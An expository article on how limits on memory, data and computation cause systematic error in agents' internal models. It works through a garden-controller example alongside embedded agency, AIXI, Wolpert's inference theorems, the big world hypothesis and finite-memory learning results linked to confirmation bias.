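# Resource-bounded approximation and systematic error in agents' internal models

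## Internal models, limited resources and systematic error

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its environment and chooses how to act on it in pursuit of some goal. To choose well, an agent needs some way of predicting what its environment will do. Its internal model is whatever in the agent encodes those predictions. A model can be explicit, like a table of probabilities, or implicit in behaviour. For example, a thermostat that cuts the heating one degree short of the target has a built-in prediction that the radiators will go on warming the room for a while.

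Real agents work under resource bounds, which are limits on memory, computation or data. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is part of its world is also smaller than that world, so it has no room for an exact model and must use an approximation. Approximations lead to errors, and if we know which resource ran short, we can often predict the direction and size of those errors.

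A cheap garden controller, for example, decides each evening whether to water the beds. It measures rainfall with a gauge and soil moisture with a probe, and it acts by opening a valve or leaving it shut. Where it is installed, rain falls on 60% of the days that follow a wet day and 20% of the days that follow a dry one, so one day in three is wet over the long run. The controller has memory for only one forecast figure, the chance of rain tomorrow, so it cannot keep separate figures for wet and dry days.

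### Random and systematic error

Suppose five copies of the controller each count wet days over a different 30-day month. They count 9, 11, 10, 8 and 12, and store frequencies of 0.30, 0.37, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40. The scatter among these figures is random error, and it averages out, since their mean is 0.33, the true long-run frequency.

After a wet day, though, the right forecast is 0.60, so the average of the five copies is 0.27 too low. After a dry day, the right forecast is 0.20, so the average is 0.13 too high. These gaps are systematic error because their direction is predictable and averaging more copies, even five thousand, would not remove them.

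Definitions of systematic error differ in a way that matters for internal models. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error*, a primer on dietary surveys, limits the term to measurements that consistently depart from the truth in the same direction. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, also includes error that "varies in a predictable manner" and defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably. The controller shows why the wider definition is better. Its shortfall after wet days and its excess after dry days cancel exactly over a year, because dry days are twice as common, so an auditor who checked only the annual average would find nothing wrong.

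JCGM adds that people can correct for a systematic error once they know of it. This is usually easy for an instrument on a bench, but the controller would have to add 0.27 after wet days and subtract 0.13 after dry ones. That would require storing a second figure, and the error arose because the controller had no room for one.

### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, two machine-learning researchers, set out a finer accounting. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), compare four predictors by their average loss on new data. Write A for the loss of the best possible predictor, B for the best one in the family that the agent can represent, C for the member of that family that best fits the agent's data, and D for the predictor that the agent really ends up with. Then

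D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

The first term is approximation error, which arises because even the best available model is wrong. The second is estimation error, which arises because there are too few data to identify that model. The third is optimization error, which comes from stopping the calculation early.

The controller example gives numbers for all of them. The loss on any day is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The controller's best single forecast is 0.33, but in the month with 12 wet days, the data give 0.40. If the controller starts from 0.50, each pass through its records halves the distance to the figure in the data, and its battery allows one pass, it stops at 0.45.

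| Part of the error | What ran short | Effect on the forecast | Added loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Memory | 0.33 in place of 0.60 or 0.20 | 0.0356 |
| Estimation | Data | 0.40 in place of 0.33 | 0.0044 |
| Optimization | Computation | 0.45 in place of 0.40 | 0.0092 |

The total is 0.0492, most of it due to memory. The last line can be negative in a single month. With 8 wet days, for example, the finished calculation gives 0.27 and the interrupted one gives 0.38, which happens to be closer to 0.33. Bottou and Bousquet therefore average over all the samples the agent might have drawn.

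An agent cannot reduce approximation, estimation and optimization error all at once. A larger family of models lowers approximation error, but it raises estimation error and usually takes longer to search. More data reduce estimation error but take longer to process. Stopping the search sooner saves time but adds optimization error. If data are scarce and time is plentiful, the agent should finish the calculation. Bottou and Bousquet show that if time is scarce, the agent can do better by calculating roughly and using the time saved to look at more examples.

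Their main example is stochastic gradient descent, a method that adjusts a model after each randomly chosen example instead of after a pass through all of them. It is slow to reach a precise answer, because ten times the precision takes about ten times as many steps, while ordinary gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps. Yet in their analysis, which covers linear models with well-behaved losses, stochastic methods predict new data best within a fixed computing time, so some optimization error is worth accepting when time is limited.

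Like approximation error, the other two kinds of error can be systematic, as the interrupted controller shows. It always starts from 0.50 and stops halfway, so over many months its figure averages 0.42, when the best single figure is 0.33. This pull towards the starting point is as systematic as any error that the memory limit produces.

Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, prove the general relation for a broad class of losses that includes squared error. Bias, the statistician's measure of systematic error, is the gap between the best possible predictor and the average of the models the agent would learn from all the samples it might have seen. It equals approximation error plus "estimation bias", which compares that average model with the best one in the agent's model family. Estimation bias can be negative, since an average of simple models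 may be richer than any one of them. In an experiment with decision trees, which predict through a chain of yes-or-no questions, bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six questions even though approximation error remained. An absence of bias is therefore weak evidence that an agent's models are rich enough.

### Bayesian updating, divergence and regret

Talk of error needs a standard of correctness, and the usual one for beliefs is Bayesian updating. The agent begins with a set of hypotheses and gives each a prior probability P(h). When evidence e arrives, it replaces the prior with

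P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e),

where P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Give a roomier controller two hypotheses about its site: "dry site", with a 20% chance of rain every day, and "wet site", with 60%. Let the priors be 0.75 and 0.25. It rains. The wet site scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the dry site 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so each now has probability 0.5. After a second day of rain the wet site stands at 0.75.

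An ideal Bayesian carries out this calculation exactly, over any number of hypotheses, with no limit on memory or computation. It also knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The rule requires this because an agent cannot determine P(e | h) without working out what the hypothesis implies.

Updating can favour only hypotheses that are already in the set. Realizability is the condition that the true environment is in the set and has a prior above zero. The two-hypothesis controller does not meet this condition, because rain depends on the previous day's weather in the true environment but not under either hypothesis. Its set is therefore a misspecified model, meaning one that leaves out the true environment.

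To say how bad a false model is, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* traces to a 1951 paper by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For a true distribution P and a model Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

the average, over data drawn from P, of how much more probability P gave to what happened than Q did, on a logarithmic scale. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A constant forecast of 0.33 costs the controller 0.21 bits on a day after rain and 0.06 bits on a day after none, or 0.11 bits a day on average. The measure is lopsided. Forecasting 10% for something that never happens costs 0.15 bits a day, while forecasting zero for something that happens 10% of the time costs an infinite amount.

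Meteorologists can also score forecasts using Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* splits the score into parts, including reliability (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and resolution (whether the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones). A forecaster can be well calibrated and still make a large systematic error. For example, the constant forecast of 0.33 is perfectly reliable, because it rains on a third of the days to which it applies, but it has no resolution.

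Regret is the shortfall of an agent's performance against a stated benchmark. Bayesian updating has a strong regret guarantee, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that it does not need realizability. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. The agent's probability for a whole run of weather is the sum, over hypotheses, of the prior times the probability under that hypothesis, so it is at least as large as any one term. Taking negative logarithms shows that the agent's total loss exceeds the loss of any hypothesis h by at most log (1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior of h, however long the run and whatever produced it. For the dry site, with its prior of 0.75, the limit is 0.42 bits in total.

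That benchmark is weak, because the dry site, the better of the two hypotheses in this valley, still does worse than the true process by about 0.18 bits every day. Over a year, the Bayesian controller therefore loses at most 0.42 bits relative to its best hypothesis, but about 67 bits relative to the true process. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, probabilities may also be uncalibrated, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

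### Two standards of error

The choice of benchmark affects the size of an error and can determine whether there is an error at all. An ideal Bayesian whose prior includes the right hypothesis, and who has long experience of the valley, would forecast 0.60 after a wet day. The controller's 0.33 is badly wrong by that standard, but it is the best forecast possible for a controller that stores only one figure, because no other single figure gives a lower average loss.

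The statistician Leonard Savage gave a purer case in 1967, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so an ideal Bayesian would be certain of it, and treating all ten digits as equally likely is a mistake. But if the prize is ten dollars and the computation costs twenty, working out the digit would be foolish. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

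The second standard comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists of the time assumed an "economic man" who knew his options clearly and had the skill to calculate the best one. Simon wanted a definition of rational choice that fitted the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He treated some of the chooser's own limits as constraints of the problem, alongside facts about the outside world. He tried the idea on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each side gives about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By searching for a clearly good move instead of the best one, Simon had to examine fewer than a hundred.

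Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", kept maximizing expected utility (the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as the norm for rational choice in his early writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He distinguished how an organism should behave, given its limits, from what would look rational "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". Later writers made the first of these more precise in two ways. Bounded optimality means being the best program that the agent's hardware can run in its environment, and resource rationality means making the best trade-off between accuracy and the resources used in thinking.

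Neither standard excuses every shortcut. Simon acknowledged that the approximations organisms use may not be the best ones, even at the level of complexity they can handle. If the garden controller had enough battery for a second pass through the records, its 0.45 is an error by both standards. For any systematic error, one has to ask how much of the gap between the agent and the ideal Bayesian a better design could close with the same resources. This is often hard to determine because it requires knowing the agent's actual limits, and Simon thought that organisms generally do not know how much of their resources their own search uses.

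## Why an agent cannot model its whole world exactly

The garden controller's approximation error comes from its limited memory and would disappear if the controller could store one more figure. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that no amount of memory would give an agent an exact model of its whole world. The agent is part of that world, so a fully detailed model would have to include the agent and the model itself. The part describing the agent would alone need to be as big as the whole agent.

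"Embedded Agency" illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, because his mind is outside the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so to model it exactly she would have to predict her own choices too.

Counting states shows the size problem. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If the rest of the world holds W bits, the whole world has 2ⁿ⁺ᵂ possible states. Each memory state can correctly describe only one state of the rest of the world, so the memory is an exact record in at most 2ⁿ of those cases. Even if W is only 10, that is one case in 1,024. An agent could still be exactly right if the world only ever occupied a small, regular subset of its possible states, and the main objection to this argument starts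 from that possibility.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The standard mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. Each program q starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program at about a millionth. AIXI drops every program that conflicts with what it has observed. If it has one action left to take, it picks the action a with the largest value of

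Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a),

where the sum runs over the surviving programs and r(q, a) is the reward that program q gives for a. With more actions to come, it works backwards from the last one.

No computer can carry out this calculation, because some of the programs run forever without output and no general method can identify them all. AIXI considers every computable world, but none of them can contain AIXI itself, because it is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment lies outside AIXI's hypotheses, so realizability fails.

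Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than its environment. They do not object that it is impractical, since theorists can learn a good deal from a model that nobody could run. They also point out that, although AIXI's predictions have bounded loss against any computable predictor, by the same reasoning that applied to the Bayesian controller, the known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

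An obvious repair is to let AIXI treat its own actions as data, which the same programs must explain along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this version in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider an environment that returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as its next observation, and prove that for some infinite sequence of actions the modified predictor never becomes reliably sure of this rule. However, their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and they do not know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. They also prove that the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

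### Short descriptions of large worlds

Critics of the embedded-agent argument reject the inference that an agent must be smaller than the world because it is part of the world. A part can have a longer description than the whole. A library of every possible 400-page book can be described in one line, but most of its books have no description much shorter than their own text. Self-description also doesn't have to lead to an infinite regress. A quine, which is a program that prints its own complete source code, avoids the regress by storing one piece of text and using it both as instructions and as the data to print. Similarly, an agent could hold a program for the whole world in which the agent appears in a different but equivalent form.

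The objection shows that an agent could contain a correct description of its world. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still work out the consequences only very roughly. But to make predictions from the description, the agent has to run it forward, which takes working memory and time.

A machine can have too little memory to reproduce a pattern even when the pattern's rule is short. Suppose a machine must give a signal on every millionth step. The rule fits on one line, but counting to a million takes 20 bits of memory. A machine with 10 bits and no outside input has only 1,024 possible states, so within 1,024 steps it must return to an earlier one and repeat itself from then on. It therefore cannot keep signaling at million-step intervals.

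Conway's Game of Life shows how quickly the memory and computation needed for exact prediction can grow. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which a short rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent could store the rule in a few lines of code. But to predict one cell 100 steps ahead by direct simulation, it must start from a block of 201 × 201 cells (40,401 in all) and compute about 1.3 million cell updates. Predicting 1,000 steps ahead takes about 4 million cells and 1.3 billion updates, roughly a hundred times the data and a thousand times the computation.

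An agent can sometimes avoid computation by storing more. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses the term computational depth for the least work needed to produce an output from a description close to the shortest possible. An agent that can't do that much work needs a longer description, potentially a much longer one. For example, the program Hashlife speeds up the Game of Life by storing blocks of cells with their later states and reusing them when the same block recurs, so the speedup depends on how often blocks repeat. An agent short of both memory and time may be unable to run the short description or store the long one.

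The objection therefore mainly changes the kind of error the agent makes. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, an agent with a correct description that takes too much computation to use fully has no approximation error, but its forecasts have optimization error because it stops calculating early. The size of the shortfall depends on how complex the world is relative to the agent. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2020) modelled learners as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of memory states. In very simple worlds, the best such learner's long-run payoff came close to the Bayesian benchmark, but the gap widened as the world became more complex. In big worlds, it could be best for the learner to ignore some possibilities entirely.

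### Predicting oneself

An agent also cannot always predict a world that reacts to its forecasts, however large its model is. If the garden controller has a display that forecasts at six o'clock whether the valve will be open at seven, and a circuit reads the display and sets the valve to the opposite, the forecast will be wrong.

1. Suppose the forecast is always right.
2. If the display reads "open", the circuit keeps the valve shut, and the forecast is wrong.
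3. If the display reads "shut", the circuit opens the valve, and the forecast is wrong again.
4. The display has no other reading, so the forecast cannot always be right.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. More memory or a faster processor would not help, because the controller could work out exactly how its circuit responds to each reading and still have no correct reading to display.

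The conclusion is narrow. A controller whose circuit follows the display would predict itself perfectly. A gardener who knows the circuit can also predict the valve without error, as long as the forecast is not shown on the display. The argument concerns only the valve's position, so it is no reason to expect errors about tomorrow's rain.

Probabilities can also remove the contradiction. If the display shows a probability p that the valve will be open, and the controller opens the valve with probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 0.5 is correct. If the controller instead opens the valve only when p is below 0.5, no forecast is correct, because the true probability is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.5 becomes correct again if the controller tosses a coin when p is exactly 0.5.

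Agents also face this problem when they predict each other. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the builders read each draft and build the road to prove it wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, if two players could both predict each other better than chance and both tried to win, each would likewise act to make the other's prediction wrong. Game theory's solution is for each player to play each move with probability 1/3. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, they enter an infinite loop.

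Reflective oracles extend the coin-tossing solution to agents in general. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, and a reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. It gives random answers wherever a fixed answer would cause a contradiction. Wyeth and Hutter report that an AIXI with access to such an oracle is no less computable than the environments it considers, so realizability holds again. A program can approximate the oracle with ever better guesses. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the construction solves the problem of self-reference but not the problem of size.

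An agent that correctly predicts its own action also has trouble evaluating the alternatives. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and already knows which one it will take. To compare the two, it needs to calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the other bill. It assigns that action zero probability, so the standard formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant treat how an agent should reason about actions it knows it will not take as an open problem.

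### Wolpert's theorems on inference devices

The contrary controller needed a circuit that reads its own forecast. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a similar limit without such a circuit, and the limit applies to observation and memory as well as prediction. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup X(u) is the device's configuration in history u, including the question it is to answer. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ of Γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

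Now let Γ be the opposite of the device's conclusion Y, so that Γ = −Y. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup that always gives the right answer to "Is Γ equal to +1?" Under that setup, Y would have to be +1 exactly when Γ is +1, which is when Y is −1. That is impossible, so every device has at least one yes-or-no question that no setup can guarantee it will answer correctly.

Wolpert turns this into a physical example. In a deterministic universe, a computer's display reads yes or no at noon. The laws of physics carry every noon state of the universe in which the display reads yes forward to a midnight state, and these midnight states form a set. At noon, the computer is asked whether the universe's midnight state will lie outside that set. If it answers yes, the state will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the state will be outside, so both answers are wrong. The computer would still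 fail if it had unlimited time, powers beyond those of any ordinary computer, or even the correct answer as part of its input. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that the devices need no capacity for self-reference.

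The same 2007 paper shows that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it, so the theorem does not make any fact unknowable to every device. Wolpert also notes that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people want answers to particular questions, not every possible one. The theorem is of little use for studying systematic error. It guarantees that each device fails on one question, built from that device's own answer, but it does not give the size or direction of errors on ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Those errors depend on memory, data and working time.

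### The big world hypothesis and tracking

According to the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in a 2024 paper, an agent smaller than its world usually cannot predict everything relevant to its goal with near-perfect accuracy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that learn through reward, quotes their statement that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In an earlier talk, which the Canadian institute Amii summarised, Javed said that such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. The resulting shortfall is approximation error, since more experience would not remove it.

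The thesis gives Javed and Sutton's core reason why bigger computers would not solve the problem, which is that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. Sutton gives a reason to expect this in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The world contains many other agents, so each agent is only a small part of it. If those other agents also get more memory, there is more to predict.

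The opposing view is that the solutions to real problems are often simple, even though the world may be vast. The garden controller supports this view. No computer could model the atmosphere above the valley exactly, but the controller needs only two stored figures, 0.60 and 0.20, to make the best forecast from the previous day's weather. The thesis treats the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, as its rival. This hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared model of reality. If that is right, an agent that trains in a rich enough simulation should be able to act in the real world without further learning.

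In the Sequoia Capital interview, the interviewer pointed out that many newer self-driving car companies train their systems mainly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replied that engineers keep correcting the simulator whenever it fails to match real roads, so people are doing the continual learning on the system's behalf. The example shows that a simulation can be good enough to be useful and that someone has to maintain it, but it does not settle the dispute. Both views are hypotheses about which problems are common, and each may be right about some problems.

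If the big world hypothesis holds for a problem, the agent should track, which means continually adapting an approximate solution to current conditions instead of settling on one solution permanently. Sutton argues that an agent is only in one part of the world at a time, so it should fit its limited model to that part.

Tracking can reduce error even if the laws of the environment never change. Suppose the garden controller is moved to a valley with longer spells of weather, where it rains on 90% of the days after a wet day and 5% of the days after a dry one. One day in three is still wet, so the best fixed figure is still 0.33, with an average squared loss of 0.222 a day. If the controller instead moves its one stored figure halfway towards each day's outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, its loss falls to 0.077, close to the 0.062 of an exact model. At the original site, where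 spells are shorter, the same rule only matches the fixed figure. A controller that could store two figures would do better at both sites by learning the right pair and then keeping them fixed. Whether tracking helps therefore depends on the structure of the environment as well as the agent's lack of memory.

### An agent inside its own environment

Researchers usually study big worlds by imposing an artificial limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the limit from the environment instead. Their environment can simulate any algorithm, and each small piece of it changes by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a machine within a finite patch of this environment. Some cells carry its inputs, some carry its outputs, and the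 rest hold its internal state, which changes only through the environment's rule. The environment is infinite, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, however large the agent's patch, there are always patterns of behaviour the agent cannot produce.

They then propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Interactivity is

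K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but follows from what came before. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple to begin with, and an agent that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help describe its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its highest possible interactivity, and that this limit rises as capacity grows.

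K is uncomputable in general, so in practice prediction error replaces it. The agent has a predictor of its own behaviour. Its score is the error of a frozen copy of that predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning, measured over a short run of future actions. An agent with this goal provably does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from the definition of the score, because once the predictor stops changing, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. The theorem shows that a problem with this property exists, but not how many real problems share it.

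One experiment removes the outside world. At each step, a policy network turns its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, into a new one, and a simple linear predictor tries to learn the pattern. The policy scores well when a frozen predictor gets its actions wrong and the learning predictor gets them right. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept their score up. They produced slowly shifting waves, which a fixed linear predictor can follow only briefly. Adding width raised the score slightly, and adding depth raised it a lot. Deep networks with nonlinear ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

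This result is surprising because nonlinear networks can represent everything that linear ones can and much more. It suggests that an agent's ability to keep adapting is separate from the range of models it can represent. But the networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues warn that their training method may account for part of the difference. The method calculates each update through ten successive learning steps, so a four-layer network behaves like a forty-layer one, and training at that depth can become unstable.

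## How limited memory distorts belief

An agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot keep every observation, so each new one must either overwrite something or go unrecorded. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out exactly how much error this limit causes in a very simple learning problem. One of two hypotheses is true, and a learner receives an endless stream of noisy, independent signals about which one it is. The learner's memory has N possible states. An update rule determines the next state based on the current state and the latest signal, sometimes using a coin toss. A decision rule assigns a guess to each state. Neither rule may change over time, and the learner's score is the long-run share of its guesses that are wrong.

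Suppose the garden controller has to learn whether its beds are clay or sand, which are equally likely at the start. Each day a probe gives a high or a low reading, and the probability of a high reading is 0.6 on clay and 0.4 on sand. An ideal Bayesian would need to store only the number of high readings minus the number of low ones, and would eventually become certain of the soil. But that difference can grow without limit, so a controller with only three memory states, "sand", "unsure" and "clay", cannot store it. Instead, a high reading moves the controller one step towards "clay", and a low reading one step towards "sand".

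### Why the error never reaches zero

A memory state is good evidence for clay if the controller spends much more time in it on clay than on sand. In the long run, moves from "unsure" to "clay" must be as frequent as moves back. On clay soil, the controller moves up from "unsure" with probability 0.6 and back down with probability 0.4, so it spends 1.5 times as long in "clay" as in "unsure". On sandy soil the two probabilities swap, and it spends only two-thirds as long. The odds for clay are therefore 1.5 ÷ 2/3 = 2.25 times as high in "clay" as in "unsure". High readings, which move the controller into "clay", are more common on clay soil, and low readings, which move it out, are rarer there. Each of these differences contributes a factor of 1.5.

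Hellman and Cover proved that no update rule can separate neighbouring states by more than this factor. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), gives the general limit. With N states, the odds at the two ends of the memory can differ by a factor of at most γ^(N−1), where γ is the likelihood ratio of the signal that most favours the first hypothesis divided by the ratio of the signal that least favours it. With three states, that is 2.25², or about 5.06. Error is lowest when this range is split evenly, with odds of 2.25 to 1 for clay at one end and 2.25 to 1 for sand at the other. Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of 69%, so the controller will be wrong at least 31% of the time, however long it runs.

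For two kinds of signal, each correct with probability p, the best long-run success rate is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(N−1)).

With p = 0.6, this gives 69% for three memory states, 83.5% for five and 96% for nine. The error shrinks exponentially as memory grows, but no finite memory removes it unless some signal rules out a hypothesis completely.

Hellman and Cover also solved the case where one hypothesis is more likely from the start. If the prior odds are greater than γ^(N−1), the learner does best to ignore its signals. For example, a three-state controller that starts 90% sure of clay has prior odds of 9 to 1, which is greater than γ² = 5.06, so it should always guess clay. With five states it should use its readings, but they reduce its error only from 10% to about 8.3%.

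The limit holds only because the rules cannot change over time. Berg and colleagues report that if tracking time doesn't use up any of the learner's memory, three memory states are enough to bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Cover's earlier four-state method illustrates how this can work. The learner divides time into longer and longer blocks and changes its guess only when every signal in a block is the same. With the right block lengths, runs that support the false hypothesis eventually stop, while runs that support the true one keep occurring. But counting the days takes more and more memory, so Berg and colleagues exclude rules that change over time.

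### Why the best rule almost never leaves its extreme states

A three-state controller that reacts to every reading falls short of 69% accuracy because it spends almost a third of its time in "unsure", where its guess is no better than a coin toss. It can do better by staying in "sand" or "clay" after most contrary readings. Let r be the probability that it leaves an extreme state when a contrary reading arrives.

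| r | Time spent in "unsure" | Long-run success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 68.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 60.0% |

Lowering r slows departures from the extreme states in the same proportion on both soils, so those states remain just as informative in the long run. With r = 0.01, a controller stays in "clay" for an average of 167 days when that is wrong and 250 days when it is right. But if r is zero, the controller never leaves the first extreme state it enters, so only its first reading counts. The success rate therefore climbs towards 69.2% as r shrinks towards zero, but drops to 60% when r equals zero. This is why, as Hellman and Cover noted, there is generally no optimal rule, although there are rules as close to the limit as one likes.

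Rare departures need a source of randomness. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, showed that for any memory size, there are problems in which every deterministic rule does hardly better than guessing, while a randomized rule with only two states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any one problem, a deterministic rule can always make up the difference with a fixed number of extra bits, which is a negligible share of a large memory.

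The economist Andrea Wilson used this engineering result to explain human bias. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003) considers an agent that acts only once, at an unknown date. Before each signal, the process ends with small probability η. When it ends, the agent must choose an action, which succeeds if it matches the true hypothesis. As η approaches zero, the best success rate approaches the value given by the formula above.

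How small r should be depends on how long the process is expected to last. Suppose η is 0.001, so the controller expects about a thousand readings. With r = 0.1, the odds for clay are about 2.23 times as high in "clay" as in "unsure", close to the full 2.25. With r = 0.001, the factor is only 1.71, because the process usually ends before the controller can leave a wrong extreme state. Wilson proves that the best r goes to zero as η does, but more slowly. An agent that never left its extreme states would perform only as if it had about half as many memory states, which for five states means 69% instead of 83.5%. Outside the extreme states, the best rule is to move one step after every signal.

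### Confirmation bias, first impressions and confidence

In Wilson's model, confirmation bias follows from the small r. Once the agent is as convinced as its memory allows, it ignores almost all contrary evidence, even though its belief may be far from certain (69% in the three-state controller). An ideal Bayesian also eventually becomes hard to persuade, but only when it is almost sure to be right.

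The order of the evidence then matters, which it never does under Bayes' rule when the signals are independent. Suppose the readings are high, low, low, and r is 0.01. The first reading takes the controller from "unsure" to "clay", and it has a 98% chance of staying there through the next two. If the order is low, low, high, the controller almost certainly ends in "sand". An ideal Bayesian would put the probability of sand at 60% in both cases. Wilson proves that first impressions have too much weight over short sequences and recent signals have too much weight over very long ones. By the end of a very long sequence, the agent has left its first extreme state and the early evidence no longer has any effect, but a run of late signals can still move it.

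Limited memory can also make an agent overconfident after a little evidence and underconfident after a lot. Wilson shows that an agent in memory state i of N, counting up from the lowest, holds the belief of a Bayesian who has seen i − 1 high signals and N − i low ones. Moving up one state replaces a remembered low signal with a high one, so the agent's belief changes as much as if two high signals had arrived. A five-state controller that starts in its middle state goes from 50% to 69% after one high signal and to 83.5% after two, while a Bayesian goes to 60% and then 69%. After ten high signals in a row, the Bayesian is 98% sure, but the controller is still at 83.5% because it has no higher state.

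Yet the controller's figures are correct in the long run. It has no clock, so it cannot distinguish one high reading on the first day from a thousand mixed readings that left it in the same memory state. Clay is the right answer 69% of the times it is in that state. Only an observer who knows that the controller has had just one reading can see that it is overconfident.

Wilson cites experiments in which people drew bold conclusions from small samples and were too cautious about large ones, as the model predicts. The match is only qualitative, since Wilson did not fit the model to the data.

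With more than two kinds of signal, the agent wastes more evidence. If the end is far enough off, Wilson's best rule ignores every signal except the strongest one on each side. The agent has time to wait for these signals, and a memory state is more informative if only strong evidence leads to it. The rule also treats the two remaining signals as equally strong, even if they are not. Suppose one favours clay by 4 to 1 and the other favours sand by 2.25 to 1. The agent's odds change by a factor of nine after either signal, so it overreacts to both, and more to the weaker one.

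The published version of the paper, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), derives its results by treating memory as a game in which a new player runs each memory state in each period. According to the paper, the best rule can explain behaviour such as "stickiness", salience, confirmation bias and polarization.

### How the same evidence can drive two agents apart

Two agents with limited memory can see the same signals and change their beliefs in opposite directions. In Wilson's example, each agent has four memory states, with state 4 the most favourable to the "high" hypothesis. One agent starts in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both then see a low signal followed by two high ones. If each signal is correct with probability 0.6, their beliefs in the high hypothesis change as follows.

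| Signal | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | State 2, 40% | State 3, 60% |
| Low | State 1, 23% | State 2, 40% |
| High | State 1, 23% | State 3, 60% |
| High | State 1, 23% | State 4, 77% |

The first agent reaches its lowest state straight away and then almost certainly ignores both high signals. The second can move down and then back up. Two Bayesians who started at 40% and 60% would both have become more confident in the high hypothesis, ending at 50% and 69%.

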